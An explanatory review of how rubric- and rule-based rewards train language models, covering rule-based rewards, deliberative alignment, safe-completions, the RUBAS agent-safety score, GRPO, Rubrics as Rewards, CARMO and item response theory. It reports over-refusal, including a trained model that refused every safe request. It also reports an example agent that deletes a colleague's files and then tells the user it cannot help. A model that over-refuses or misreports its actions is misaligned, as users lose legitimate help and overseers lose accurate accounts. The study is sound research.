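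| Response | Refuses | Judgmental | Disallowed | Rule-based reward | Reward model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short apology and refusal | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Refusal with a lecture | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Working code | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −2.7 | 2.0 | −0.7 |

The short refusal earns 2 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.1 − 3 × 0 = 1.6 points from the rules and 0.5 from the reward model. On the reward model's score alone, the working code would rank first, and the loss for ranking it above the short refusal would be 1 + 2.0 − 0.5 = 2.5. With the rules added, each response outscores the next by more than one point. The loss is then zero, so the fitting procedure does not increase the weights further. This keeps the rules from outweighing what the reward model has learned about good answers.

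However, the two parts are simply added. If the reward model gave the code 5 points instead of 2, the code's total would be 2.3 and it would score higher than the short refusal. The weights therefore suit only the reward model they were fitted to, and a developer who replaces that model should fit them again.

### Comparison with human feedback

Mu and colleagues compared three versions of a large model. The first learned only from judgements of helpfulness. The second also learned from human rankings of responses to safety-related prompts, and the third used rule-based rewards instead of those rankings. Researchers on the team judged the responses without knowing which model had produced them.

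| Training | Responses without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety rankings | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Rule-based rewards cut needless refusals from about 15% to 3%, but they also led to more unsafe responses. On a set of unsafe messages from real chatbot users, an automatic check found disallowed content in 4.0% of responses from the rule-trained model and 0.2% from the model trained on human rankings. Mu and colleagues summarise the human evaluation with an F1 score, which was 97.1 for the rule-trained model and 91.7 for the model trained on human rankings. F1 treats unsafe responses and needless refusals as equally bad, so a developer who thinks giving bomb instructions is much worse than refusing a harmless question could reasonably prefer the model trained on human rankings.

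The first model trained on the human rankings refused every safe request in the test. Only a third of the safe prompts in the data included a refusal marked as bad, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The researchers added more bad refusals and retrained the model, and the table shows the retrained version. Better-balanced data might have narrowed the gap further. But the initial failure also supports their case for rules, because a rule-based reward penalises every needless refusal in training, however rare such refusals are in the data. With a smaller model, adding the rules to the reward model built on human rankings reduced needless refusals by 16 percentage points.

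OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* states that the company has used the method since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini. The experiments used a simplified set of guidelines, so their error rates do not apply to those products. OpenAI says the method suits clear rules better than subjective tasks such as writing a good essay, and suggests using rules for specific requirements and human feedback for qualities like coherence. Rubrics written for each prompt later extended rule-like rewards to more of these subjective tasks.

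### Teaching the rules to the model

In all these methods, the rules shape the reward or the training labels, and the model has to infer them from which responses do well. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes teaching the rules directly. Researchers give the relevant safety rules to a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, and collect responses whose reasoning refers to the rules. They then remove the rules from the prompts and train the model on the prompts and responses, so that it learns to recall and apply the rules unaided. Next, they train it with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that is given the rules. OpenAI used this method for its o-series models and reported that o1 was better than GPT-4o at refusing malicious requests and at answering harmless ones.

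Shan and Shao group deliberative alignment with Constitutional AI as a method that applies fixed principles to every prompt. Deliberative alignment fits that description only loosely, because OpenAI selects the rules by category of request, much as it did for rule-based rewards. In both deliberative alignment and Constitutional AI, the judge assesses a whole response, without a separate reward for each proposition.

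OpenAI later changed the ideal behaviour as well. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that o3, which was trained to refuse unsafe requests, answered a technical question about igniting fireworks but refused a slightly more suspicious version that asked for the same information. For GPT-5, OpenAI therefore rewarded the safety of the answer itself. A judge scores each response from 0 to 1 for safety and again for helpfulness, and the reward is the product of the two scores. A clearly dangerous answer therefore gets a reward of 0 however helpful it is, which adding the scores would not guarantee. A refusal now gets a higher reward if it offers safe alternatives, whereas the ideal hard refusal of 2024 offered nothing beyond an apology.

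In a controlled comparison, human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, against 87% for a model trained to refuse. They found the new model's response more helpful in 53% of pairs and the other model's response more helpful in 30%.

### RUBAS: scoring what an agent does

An agent can do harm before it writes its final answer, for example by deleting a file or sending a payment. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores the agent's whole course of action on four dimensions: which tools it uses, what information ("arguments") it passes to them, what it finally tells the user, and whether it completes legitimate tasks. GPT-5.1 writes yes-or-no criteria for each training scenario. Most are simple enough for a program to check, such as whether the agent called a forbidden tool, kept a payment below a limit or included a password in a request. Only one criterion,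 whether the agent refused, needs a language model to judge it.

Each dimension gets a score from −1 (the agent meets none of the criteria) to +1 (it meets them all). The reward is a weighted average of these scores, with a penalty if the agent leaves out its reasoning. In harmful scenarios, the weights are 3 for tools, 0.5 for arguments, 2.5 for the final response and 0 for helpfulness. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete a colleague's files, and the agent deletes them but then replies that it cannot help. If it scores −1 for tools and +1 for both arguments and response, its reward is (−3 + 0.5 + 2.5)/6 = 0. A judge that read only the reply would have given it the maximum score. In harmless scenarios, helpfulness has a weight of 3 and the other dimensions 0.5 each, so an agent that does nothing gets a negative reward even if it breaks no safety rule.

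Loye and colleagues trained three open models on 2,353 artificial scenarios and compared RUBAS with a simpler reward. In harmful scenarios, the simpler reward checks only that the agent refused and used no tools. In the table, risk is the average failure rate on four safety benchmarks, and utility is the score on a test of ordinary tool use.

| Model | Risk before training | Risk with simpler reward | Risk with RUBAS | Utility before training | Utility with RUBAS |
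|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52.7% | 24.2% | 15.9% | 83.7% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.8% | 26.4% | 24.8% | 85.3% | 82.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 37.1% | Training failed | 28.2% | 68.4% | 71.0% |

RUBAS reduced risk in all three models with little loss of utility. It outperformed the simpler reward by a wide margin on Qwen3-8B but by less than two points on Qwen3-14B, so most of Qwen3-14B's improvement did not depend on having four dimensions. GLM-4.7-Flash could still use tools after RUBAS training but not after training with the simpler reward. However, 78% of one benchmark's direct attacks still succeeded against Qwen3-14B after RUBAS training, and the success rate of those attacks on GLM-4.7-Flash hardly changed.

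Loye and colleagues also removed one dimension at a time. Removing the score for the final response lowered safety by 12 points, and removing the score for tools lowered it by 5.7. Removing "argument safety" instead raised measured safety by 6.2 points and lowered utility by 3.8. Despite its name, that dimension seems mainly to have taught the agent to use its tools correctly, which a single combined score would not have shown.

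## Rubrics written for each prompt become training rewards, from 2025

In 2025, researchers began to train models on rubrics written separately for each prompt. HealthBench's physicians had already written such rubrics for evaluation. A few safety rules can cover many requests because each applies to a whole category, but an answer about a baby's fever also has to get facts right that no general rule mentions. Most of the experiments below used the same training method, which needs only one rubric score per response.

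### GRPO and the fever rubric

That method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. The policy writes several responses to one prompt, and a judge gives each response a reward *r*. GRPO then converts the reward into an advantage, which measures how the response compares with the rest of its group:

advantage = (*r* − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

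Training makes every token (a word or part of a word) in the response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Advantages further from zero produce larger changes.

Suppose the policy writes four responses to the parent of the feverish baby, and the judge scores them with the positively phrased version of the rubric, which has a maximum of 14 points.

| Response | Hospital (5) | Threshold (3) | Warning signs (2) | Avoids aspirin (4) | Reward | Advantage |
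|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 14/14 = 1.0 | 1.51 |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No | 7/14 = 0.5 | −0.41 |
| C | Yes | No | No | Yes | 9/14 = 0.643 | 0.14 |
| D | No | No | No | Yes | 4/14 = 0.286 | −1.24 |

The mean reward is 0.607 and the standard deviation is 0.26, so A's advantage is (1 − 0.607)/0.26 = 1.51. Training also makes C slightly more likely, even though it omits two things a doctor wanted, because the other responses score lower on average.

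B, which scored 0.3 under HealthBench's rule, earns 0.5 here, but the difference has no effect with GRPO. For any response to this prompt, the HealthBench score is 1.4*r* − 0.4. Subtracting the group's mean removes the 0.4, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the 1.4, so both conventions give the same advantages. The advantages differ only if the developer raises negative scores to zero. A response that only recommends aspirin would then tie with D.

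If all four responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt, whether the responses are all excellent or all dangerous. But small differences in reward can have large effects. If three responses score 1.0 and a fourth omits only the warning signs, the fourth scores 0.857 and its advantage is −1.73, which is lower than the advantage D received for giving no useful advice. A single wrong verdict from the judge could produce the same result.

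### Rubrics as Rewards

Few developers can pay physicians to write rubrics for tens of thousands of prompts. Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI had language models write them instead, using GPT-4o for medicine and o3-mini for science. The model received each question with a reference answer, as a substitute for an expert's knowledge, and labeled each criterion it wrote as essential, important, optional or pitfall. The average rubric had 7.5 criteria.

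One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a man with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends a cautious 150. One essential criterion is for giving the formula and another is for recommending a dose of about 150, so a response that gives 780 as its final answer can get credit for the first but not the second. An important criterion is for explaining that doctors correct only part of the acidosis at first, to avoid overcorrecting it.

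Gunjal and colleagues tried two forms of aggregation. In explicit aggregation, the judge gives a separate verdict on each criterion, and a formula adds up the weights of the criteria met: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.9 for a pitfall avoided, 0.7 for an important criterion and 0.3 for an optional one. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response a single holistic mark from 1 to 10.

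Gunjal and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and compared these rewards with a plain mark from 1 to 10 given without a rubric. Implicit aggregation did best overall. In the version published at the 2026 ICLR conference, they report relative improvements over the plain mark of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. HealthBench suits a model trained on rubrics, and GPT-4o mini, another small model, was the judge in both training and testing. GPQA-Diamond has fixed answers, so the smaller improvement there is better evidence that the model had learned something beyond how to satisfy a rubric.

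Models trained with explicit aggregation also beat the untrained models, but Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights brittle and hard to tune. In a separate test, removing the category labels raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while removing the pitfall criteria left it at 37.2%. Using only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. The policy seems to have benefited from more criteria, but not from labels for their importance.

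Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the pitfalls had no effect because language models are poor at predicting the mistakes a policy will make. The wording of the pitfalls may also have contributed. The instructions for writing rubrics require each pitfall to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", followed by the mistake, but the explicit formula counts meeting a pitfall criterion as good. If any of these criteria reached the judge unchanged, a response could have earned points for leaving out a warning.

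A rubric that was the same for every prompt worked poorly. It had four equally weighted criteria: the response should be correct, complete, concise and helpful. These give a judge little help with the bicarbonate question because they don't state the right dose, as the specific rubric does. GPT-4o mini has to know the dose already to decide whether the response is correct.

### What a rubric adds to a reference answer

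A judge can also get the right dose from the reference answer, without a rubric. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* lists this "reference-guided" scoring among the standard ways to use a language model as a judge. Gunjal and colleagues included it when they trained and tested on HealthBench's prompts.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, with no reward | 20.4% |
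| Mark from 1 to 10, no reference or rubric | 23.9% |
| Mark from 1 to 10, judge sees the reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without the reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with the reference | 35.9% |

The best rubric beats the plain mark by 12 points. Showing the judge the reference answer accounts for 7.8 of those points, and turning the reference into a rubric adds the other 4.2, about a third of the gain. Rubrics also had only a small advantage over reference-guided marks in the main experiments.

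A model-written rubric based on the reference scores 35.9% here and 37.2% in the test of labels and pitfalls, although the two setups appear to be the same, so differences of about a point may be noise. The weakest rubric beats the reference-guided score by only 0.3 points, though Gunjal and colleagues describe the improvement as significant. The 4.2-point difference is more convincing, but the test consists of rubrics and may favour policies trained on them.

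Some of the 4.2 points may come from knowledge that the reference answer doesn't contain. One science question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and why. The entire reference answer is "Boric acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene." The rubric has seven criteria, including one on the polarity of the two solvents and one on the chemical properties of the acid. o3-mini must have supplied most of this itself. It also copied the mistake "immulcifiers" (presumably emulsifiers) from the question, so the rubric gives points for explaining what immulcifiers do.

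Rubrics also help weak judges. When Gunjal and colleagues used Qwen-7B, their smallest judge, the trained policy scored 26.7% when the judge used rubrics and 22.0% when it gave marks without them. With GPT-4o mini as judge, the scores were 27.9% and 25.3%. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, rubrics added only 0.1 points. Still, a developer scoring millions of responses may prefer to use a strong model once to write each rubric and a cheaper one to apply it.

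The case for rubrics is strongest when there is no reference answer. With rubrics that GPT-4o wrote from the questions alone, the policy scored 34.2%, 2.5 points more than with reference-guided marks. If good references are available, a developer should try reference-guided marking first, since it is simpler, then check whether rubrics improve on it.

The reference for a rubric can be a source document instead of a model answer. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues derived rubrics from a collection of about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. The judge could consult supporting material that the policy never saw, so the policy had to answer from its own knowledge. After GRPO training, Llama-3.1-8B earned 71.7% of the available reward on new rubrics and improved on four reasoning tests unrelated to the documents, two of them in mathematics.

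### A proof about fixed criteria

Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, give a mathematical argument for writing new criteria for each prompt. They treat each criterion as a function that assigns a number to every pair of prompt and response. The true quality of a response, *R*, is another such function. A fixed rubric tries to predict *R* with a weighted sum of its criteria:

*α*₁*c*₁ + *α*₂*c*₂ + … + *α*ₙ*c*ₙ + *β*

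They prove that for any finite list of criteria, there is some *R* that no weighting of the criteria can predict better than a constant guess.

The proof treats functions as vectors. It first subtracts each function's average, so that every function averages zero. It then defines the inner product of two functions as the average of their values multiplied together over all prompt-response pairs, weighted by how often each pair occurs. Two functions are then at right angles exactly when they are uncorrelated. The *n* criteria and their weighted sums form a space of at most *n* dimensions. There are far more possible prompts and responses than criteria, so some functions lie outside that space. Subtracting from one of these functions its projection onto the space, the part that the criteria can reproduce, leaves a nonzero function *R* that is uncorrelated with every criterion.

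For this *R*, the average squared error of any weighted sum is

variance of *R* + variance of the weighted sum + (difference between their averages)²

The rubric can't reduce the first term. The other two are smallest when every *α* is zero and *β* equals the average of *R*, which means ignoring the criteria.

For example, suppose a rubric checks whether advice to a parent recommends a medicine and whether it gives the dose. The advice is acceptable if it meets both criteria or neither, because recommending a medicine without a dose is unsafe and giving only a dose is meaningless.

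| Recommends a medicine | Gives a dose | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | No |
| No | No | Yes |

If the four kinds of response are equally common, half of those that recommend a medicine are acceptable, and so are half of those that don't. The same is true of giving a dose, so neither criterion alone predicts whether a response is acceptable, and no weighted sum of the two does better. But someone who reads both verdicts together can tell which responses are acceptable. The theorem applies to rubrics that add up points, not to a judge that considers the criteria jointly, as in implicit aggregation. Adding a single criterion ("gives a dose if and only if it recommends a medicine") would also solve the problem.

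The theorem also provides little evidence of how often fixed rubrics fail on real tasks, because the proof constructs *R* after the criteria are known, so that they miss it. If one criterion is factual accuracy, *R* is a kind of quality uncorrelated with accuracy, which is hard to imagine in medicine. The theorem also applies to CARMO's own method. However many criteria a model writes for each prompt, the final score is a single function of the prompt and the response. If that function is treated as the only criterion, the same proof produces an *R* uncorrelated with it.

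Gupta and colleagues say the theorem is meant to give insight into how fixed criteria can fail, not to show that they don't work in complex real settings. The best evidence for writing criteria for each prompt therefore comes from experiments, such as the one in *Rubrics as Rewards* in which four generic criteria performed poorly.

### Checklists and preference pairs

GRPO needs a judge throughout training, because the policy keeps writing new responses. It takes less compute to score a fixed set of responses once, turn the scores into preference pairs, and train on the pairs, as Viswanathan and colleagues did in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (2025). *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) reports that Viswanathan's team generated a checklist for each instruction from the ways candidate responses failed. The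 team then combined a judge's scores with the results of small checking programs, using model-generated weights. Programs suit items such as word limits, which language models often judge badly.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the usual way to train on pairs, makes the preferred response more likely and the other one less likely. It needs neither a separate reward model nor new responses during training. But a pair records only which response scored higher, not by how much. In the fever example, A beats D by 0.714 and C beats B by 0.143, but the pairs don't show this difference. A developer can limit this loss of information by discarding pairs with close scores or using a method that compares more than two responses.

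Gupta and colleagues tested both per-prompt criteria and larger groups. They took prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and had GPT-4 Turbo write criteria for each prompt and score the existing responses. They trained two small models on either the new labels or the original ones. The table gives the models' length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares each model's answers with those of a reference model.

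| Model and training method | Original labels | CARMO labels |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, pairs (DPO) | 16.6% | 18.0% |
| Mistral 7B, several responses (SWEPO) | 20.3% | 22.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, pairs (DPO) | 16.9% | 19.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, several responses (SWEPO) | 18.9% | 22.2% |

The new labels added between 1.4 and 3.3 points. Some of that gain may come from GPT-4 Turbo's ability as a judge, since the comparison changes both the judge and the criteria. Using several responses instead of pairs helped Mistral more than the new labels did, which suggests that reducing scores to a single winner and loser wastes information.

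They also found that a judge was less accurate when it invented new criteria for each response it scored than when it wrote the criteria first and applied them to all the responses. Without a shared list, the judge may hold two responses to the same prompt to different standards.

### Expert rubrics for complex instructions

Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) returned to human-written rubrics in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*. They work at Surge AI, which sells expert-written data and so has a commercial interest in the result. Experts wrote 1,000 training prompts modelled on professional tasks, such as scheduling and business writing, each with 10 to 40 criteria (median 19).

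The experts had to read several model responses and restate what the user wanted before writing any criteria. Mehta and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish. A rubric based only on the literal request would reward a list of beginners' vocabulary.

They also warn against splitting criteria too finely. Suppose a rubric gives one point for naming a medicine, one for stating a number of milligrams and one for stating the right number. A response with a dangerous dose would still earn two of the three points. Their rule is to use the smallest unit that is still meaningful, which here would be the medicine with its correct dose.

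Each criterion then had to pass a test. The expert graded a response by hand and checked that a language-model judge agreed, then edited the response so that the correct verdict changed and checked that the judge's verdict changed too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge counted "his heart" as alliteration. The expert rewrote the criterion to specify the repetition of stressed opening consonants, after which the judge agreed with the expert on both versions of the response.

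Mehta and colleagues define a reward with three parts. Required criteria count towards a basic score, bonus criteria add to it when met, and penalty criteria subtract from it when violated. In the ComplexConstraints experiment, however, every criterion was required and all had equal weight, so the reward was the fraction of criteria met. The experiment therefore did not test how well the bonuses and penalties work.

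Before training, Qwen3-4B met 57.9% of the criteria on held-out prompts. A typical prompt had 19 criteria, and if they were independent, the model would meet all of them about once in 32,000 tries (0.579 to the power of 19). Criteria overlap, so the true rate is probably higher, but a reward given only for meeting every criterion would still have left the model very little to learn from. Training with partial credit on about 900 prompts raised the share of criteria met to 73.4%. A Qwen3 model about 60 times larger scored 73.9% without this training.

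The policy also improved on tests written by other researchers, from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF and from 41.1% to 51.2% on MultiChallenge. On the part of MultiChallenge that checks whether a model remembers earlier instructions in a conversation, its score rose from 23.6% to 45.7%, although every training prompt was a single message. Mehta and colleagues suggest that keeping track of 19 demands in one message and remembering demands from several messages are the same skill. This explanation is plausible but untested, and they trained only one model once on this data.

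Training on rubrics has reportedly improved agents too. CoreCraft simulates a company where agents use business software to handle customers' problems. Training GLM-4.6 there with GRPO on expert rubrics raised its success rate on new tasks from 25.4% to 36.8%. Its success rate on Toolathlon, a test of long tasks with unfamiliar tools, rose from 18.8% to 25.6%.

These results show that expert rubrics can train a model well, but not that experts are necessary, because no experiment trained a policy on the same prompts with model-written rubrics. Mehta and colleagues cite RubricBench, where judges were about 27 points more accurate with human rubrics than with generated ones. But in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, which measured the scores of trained policies rather than the accuracy of judges, policies trained on physicians' rubrics did slightly worse than those trained on generated ones.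 The generated rubrics in that experiment were also written with access to a reference answer, which may supply much of what an expert would add.

### Weighting criteria with item response theory

The reward also depends on how a developer combines the verdicts, and adding points can hide important differences. Response C in the fever example earned 9 points by sending the baby to hospital and avoiding aspirin. A new response, E, that gives the threshold and the warning signs and avoids aspirin, but never mentions a hospital, would also earn 3 + 2 + 4 = 9, so GRPO would treat the two as equally good.

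In September 2026, Yazdani and colleagues proposed replacing the sum with item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate a student's ability from right and wrong answers. Each criterion has a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, which measures how sharply it separates good responses from poor ones. The chance that a response of quality *z* meets the criterion is

P(met) = Φ(*a*(*z* − *b*))

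where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. When *z* equals *b*, the chance is 50%. The method assumes that qualities follow a normal distribution around zero, finds the value of *z* that best explains all the verdicts on a response, and uses it as the reward.

A neural network predicts *a* and *b* from the prompt and the wording of the criterion, so the method works on new rubrics. The researchers update the network during training, because a criterion that is hard for the policy at the start may be easy later.

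Suppose all four fever criteria have a discrimination of 1, and their difficulties are −2 for avoiding aspirin, −1 for the hospital, 0 for the warning signs and 1 for the threshold. With a standard normal distribution of quality, C gets a reward of about −0.30 and E about 0.26. This breaks the tie in favour of E, even though E doesn't send the baby to hospital, because E met three criteria, one of them hard, and the doctor's five points for urgent care no longer count. If the hospital criterion had a discrimination of 3, C would get the higher reward. But discrimination depends only on how well a criterion separates responses of different quality, so it doesn't account for the harm that could come to a baby who stays at home.

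Yazdani and colleagues acknowledge that points represent how much a criterion should count, while their method measures how informative its verdict is. The method also assumes that all the criteria in a rubric reflect one underlying quality, which their own test supports only moderately. They tried to predict each verdict on a response from its other verdicts. Given one response that met a criterion and one that did not, the method ranked them correctly 65.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A plain average of the other verdicts did just as well.

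Averaged across four datasets, Qwen3.5-4B met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria when trained with the method than with ordinary GRPO. On hard criteria in medicine and science, the gain was between 2.8 and 5.6 points. Each figure comes from a single training run. The measure counts every criterion equally, so it would not reveal a policy that had stopped giving hospital advice and met a less important criterion instead.

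The clearer benefit may be that training needs fewer verdicts from the judge. Sixteen responses and an average of 7.5 criteria require an average of 120 verdicts per prompt. Item response theory also estimates which criteria would reveal most about the current responses, so the judge can skip the rest. The policy trained with half the verdicts scored within 0.1 points of one trained by ordinary GRPO with all of them.

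*Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the rubric writer's intentions. It keeps the human weights for evaluation, but during training it gives more weight to criteria on which the policy's current responses differ, so saturated criteria count for less of the reward. This seems the safer starting point for medical advice, because the reward still takes into account a doctor's judgement of what matters.

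### Credit for steps and tokens

The reward formula used by Mehta and colleagues reduces the judge's verdicts to one number before the policy learns from them. They write that detailed rubrics give the training process information about which aspects of a task need improvement, but that information is in the separate verdicts, not the combined number. Response B in the fever example has an advantage of −0.41, and GRPO applies it to every token. The policy therefore becomes less likely to recommend aspirin, but also less likely to tell the parent to go to hospital. It can learn which part was at fault only by comparing many responses, including some that give the hospital advice without recommending aspirin.

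A rubric reward is dense in the sense that it gives partial credit, but a stricter definition also requires credit for particular parts of a response. The method in *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is dense only in the first sense. It groups criteria from many questions into shared capabilities and finds the one at which the policy is weakest. If the policy's responses rarely show that capability, the method steers half of the new responses towards it. It also adjusts the advantages to favour responses that do well on that capability. This improved the starting model by up to 7.43 points on tests of scientific question answering. However, each response still has a single advantage, which applies to all its tokens.

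With step-level credit, a judge assesses each step or sentence separately, and the verdict affects only the tokens in that part. B's sentence about the hospital would become more likely and its sentence about aspirin less likely. Gunjal and colleagues note that labels for individual steps can give denser guidance in training but are expensive to produce. Chen and colleagues describe 2026 work with rubrics that penalise spurious steps in mathematical solutions. Judging each step separately is not enough if the penalties go into one total for the solution, because the sound steps then lose credit along with the faulty ones.

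Many rubric criteria are also hard to assign to a place in the text. B doesn't state the temperature threshold, and that omission can't be traced to any token. Conciseness is a property of the whole response. Step-level credit therefore works best for criteria about something the response does, such as making a false statement or calling the wrong tool. A developer would still need a score for the whole response to cover the other criteria.

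Training can assign credit to each token without a judge. Researchers show the rubric to one copy of the policy, the teacher, and hide it from another, the student. The student writes a response, and at each token the teacher gives a probability for every possible next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Just before B writes "aspirin", the teacher should give that word a low probability, so training corrects the mistake where it occurs. The teacher can also make a missing sentence about the threshold more likely at the point where it would fit. The method depends on how well the model can apply the rubric. If the teacher applies a criterion wrongly, the student learns the same error, and no judge checks the finished response.

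## Criteria found by comparing outputs

Anyone who writes a rubric before seeing the responses has to guess what they will contain. Gunjal and colleagues suspected that their pitfall criteria had no effect because language models are poor at guessing a policy's mistakes. The alternative is to read some responses first and write criteria based on them, but then a person or an automated method has to decide whether each new criterion is a good one.

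### Qualities missing from the list

University teachers faced this problem before AI developers did. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues that no preset list of criteria is adequate for judging an essay, a design or any other open-ended work. Published lists for written work usually have 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler had earlier collected more than 50 from such lists, and that collection was still incomplete. Any rubric short enough to use therefore contains only a small sample of the possible criteria. Experienced graders also recognise some qualities they can't put into words, so no list can include them.

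Teachers may find that a work seems brilliant as a whole but doesn't excel on every criterion, or seems mediocre although it does well on each. Sometimes they can name the quality missing from the criteria, which Sadler calls an "emergent" criterion. Counting it would be unfair to students, who were promised that only the listed criteria matter, but leaving it out produces a grade that the teacher believes is wrong. According to Sadler, teachers commonly adjust the scores on the listed criteria until the total matches their overall impression.

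Sadler proposes a strict test for a list of criteria. Nobody should be able to find an outstanding work that falls short on one of the criteria or a poor work that is strong on all of them. The fever rubric fails this test because a response could meet all four of its criteria and still recommend an ice bath for the baby.

Sadler's evidence comes from conversations with academics, so it shows that these conflicts happen but not how often. In Sadler's account, a new criterion can be judged only against the expert's view of the whole work, and Sadler accepts that no independent check on that view exists. The fairness objection matters less in AI, because nobody owes a model advance notice of the criteria. But a developer comparing two models still has to score both on the same criteria.

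### Criteria drift

Shankar and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with EvalGen, their tool for developers who want automatic checks on a language model's outputs. GPT-4 reads the developer's prompt and suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, some as short programs and others as instructions for a language-model judge. Meanwhile, the developer marks a sample of outputs as good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that best matches these marks, failing many of the bad outputs and few of the good ones.

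The researchers first compared EvalGen with SPADE, a system that chooses criteria without human help. On 100 product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad ones and SPADE's nine caught 49%. Both sets wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. On information extracted from 84 medical conversations, both caught 33% of the bad outputs, though EvalGen needed three checks and SPADE five. The researchers chose EvalGen's criteria and also graded the outputs, which may have favored EvalGen.

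They then watched nine developers use EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. All nine had built products with language models and had volunteered in reply to a Twitter post about the problem. The developers were asked to assemble checks for GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers about 100 tweets. Only two graded some outputs before looking at criteria, and both found this useful. One of the others said afterwards that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

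Criteria drift, in which people revise their criteria as they grade, also made the grades less dependable. One developer twice marked an output as bad just to be consistent with earlier marks. Two others had a criterion against hashtags but meant different things by it. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one wanted the model to leave out Nike altogether, while the other wanted it to keep the name and drop the symbol. GPT-4 wrote the same check for both, which looked for the symbol and so suited only the second developer. When Shankar and colleagues asked the nine developers whether the checks matched their grades, the average answer was 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 7.

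EvalGen evaluates checks against the developer's own grades, but developers change their criteria as they grade. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would settle the criteria, because people were adapting them to the particular outputs they saw. They compare this to a court, where new cases keep changing how judges interpret the law. The 40-minute sessions were too short to show whether they are right. A developer who changes a criterion should regrade the earlier outputs, and should expect to revise the criteria again after switching to a new model.

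### Criteria from preference pairs

Few developers can do this by hand for thousands of prompts, so researchers have had language models compare the responses. *Rubricon* (2026), a paper on generating rubrics automatically, calls these methods "response-grounded". *OpenRubrics* applies the idea to preference pairs and keeps only the rubrics that reproduce the human choices. It then uses these rubrics to train a rubric writer and a judge, which together outperformed other reward models of similar size by 8.4% across several benchmarks.

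Criteria found this way are checked against recorded preferences, which are more stable than one developer's opinion. But a match shows only that a criterion is consistent with the preference, not that it explains it. Suppose the preferred answer about the feverish baby recommends going to hospital and is also longer. "Gives a detailed explanation" would reproduce the preference just as well as "says to seek urgent care". Comparing two answers also reveals only the ways they differ, so the choice of responses to compare matters a great deal. If neither answer states the temperature threshold, for example, comparing them won't produce a criterion about it.

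### Errors among the best responses

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should compare the strongest responses they can get, because errors in ranking the best responses harm training most. The argument starts from a known result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model: at the optimum, the new probability of each response is proportional to its old probability multiplied by *e*^(*r*/*β*), where *r* is the reward and *β* is the strength of the penalty.

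They measure true quality as a response's rank among the starting model's responses, so it is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The rewards have the same spread but may be in the wrong order. If *β* is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a response with reward 1 over a response with reward 0 by *e*^10, or about 22,000. About 63% of the trained policy's responses then come from the top tenth by reward, and fewer than 0.01% come from the bottom tenth. The average true quality of the trained policy is

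∫₀¹ *q*(*u*) *e*^(*u*/*β*) d*u* / (*β*(*e*^(1/*β*) − 1))

where *q*(*u*) is the true quality of a response whose reward is *u*. The table applies this formula to a correct reward and two faulty ones. One ranks the worst half of the responses in reverse order and the rest correctly, and the other does the same to the best half.

| Penalty *β* | Correct reward | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed |
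|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

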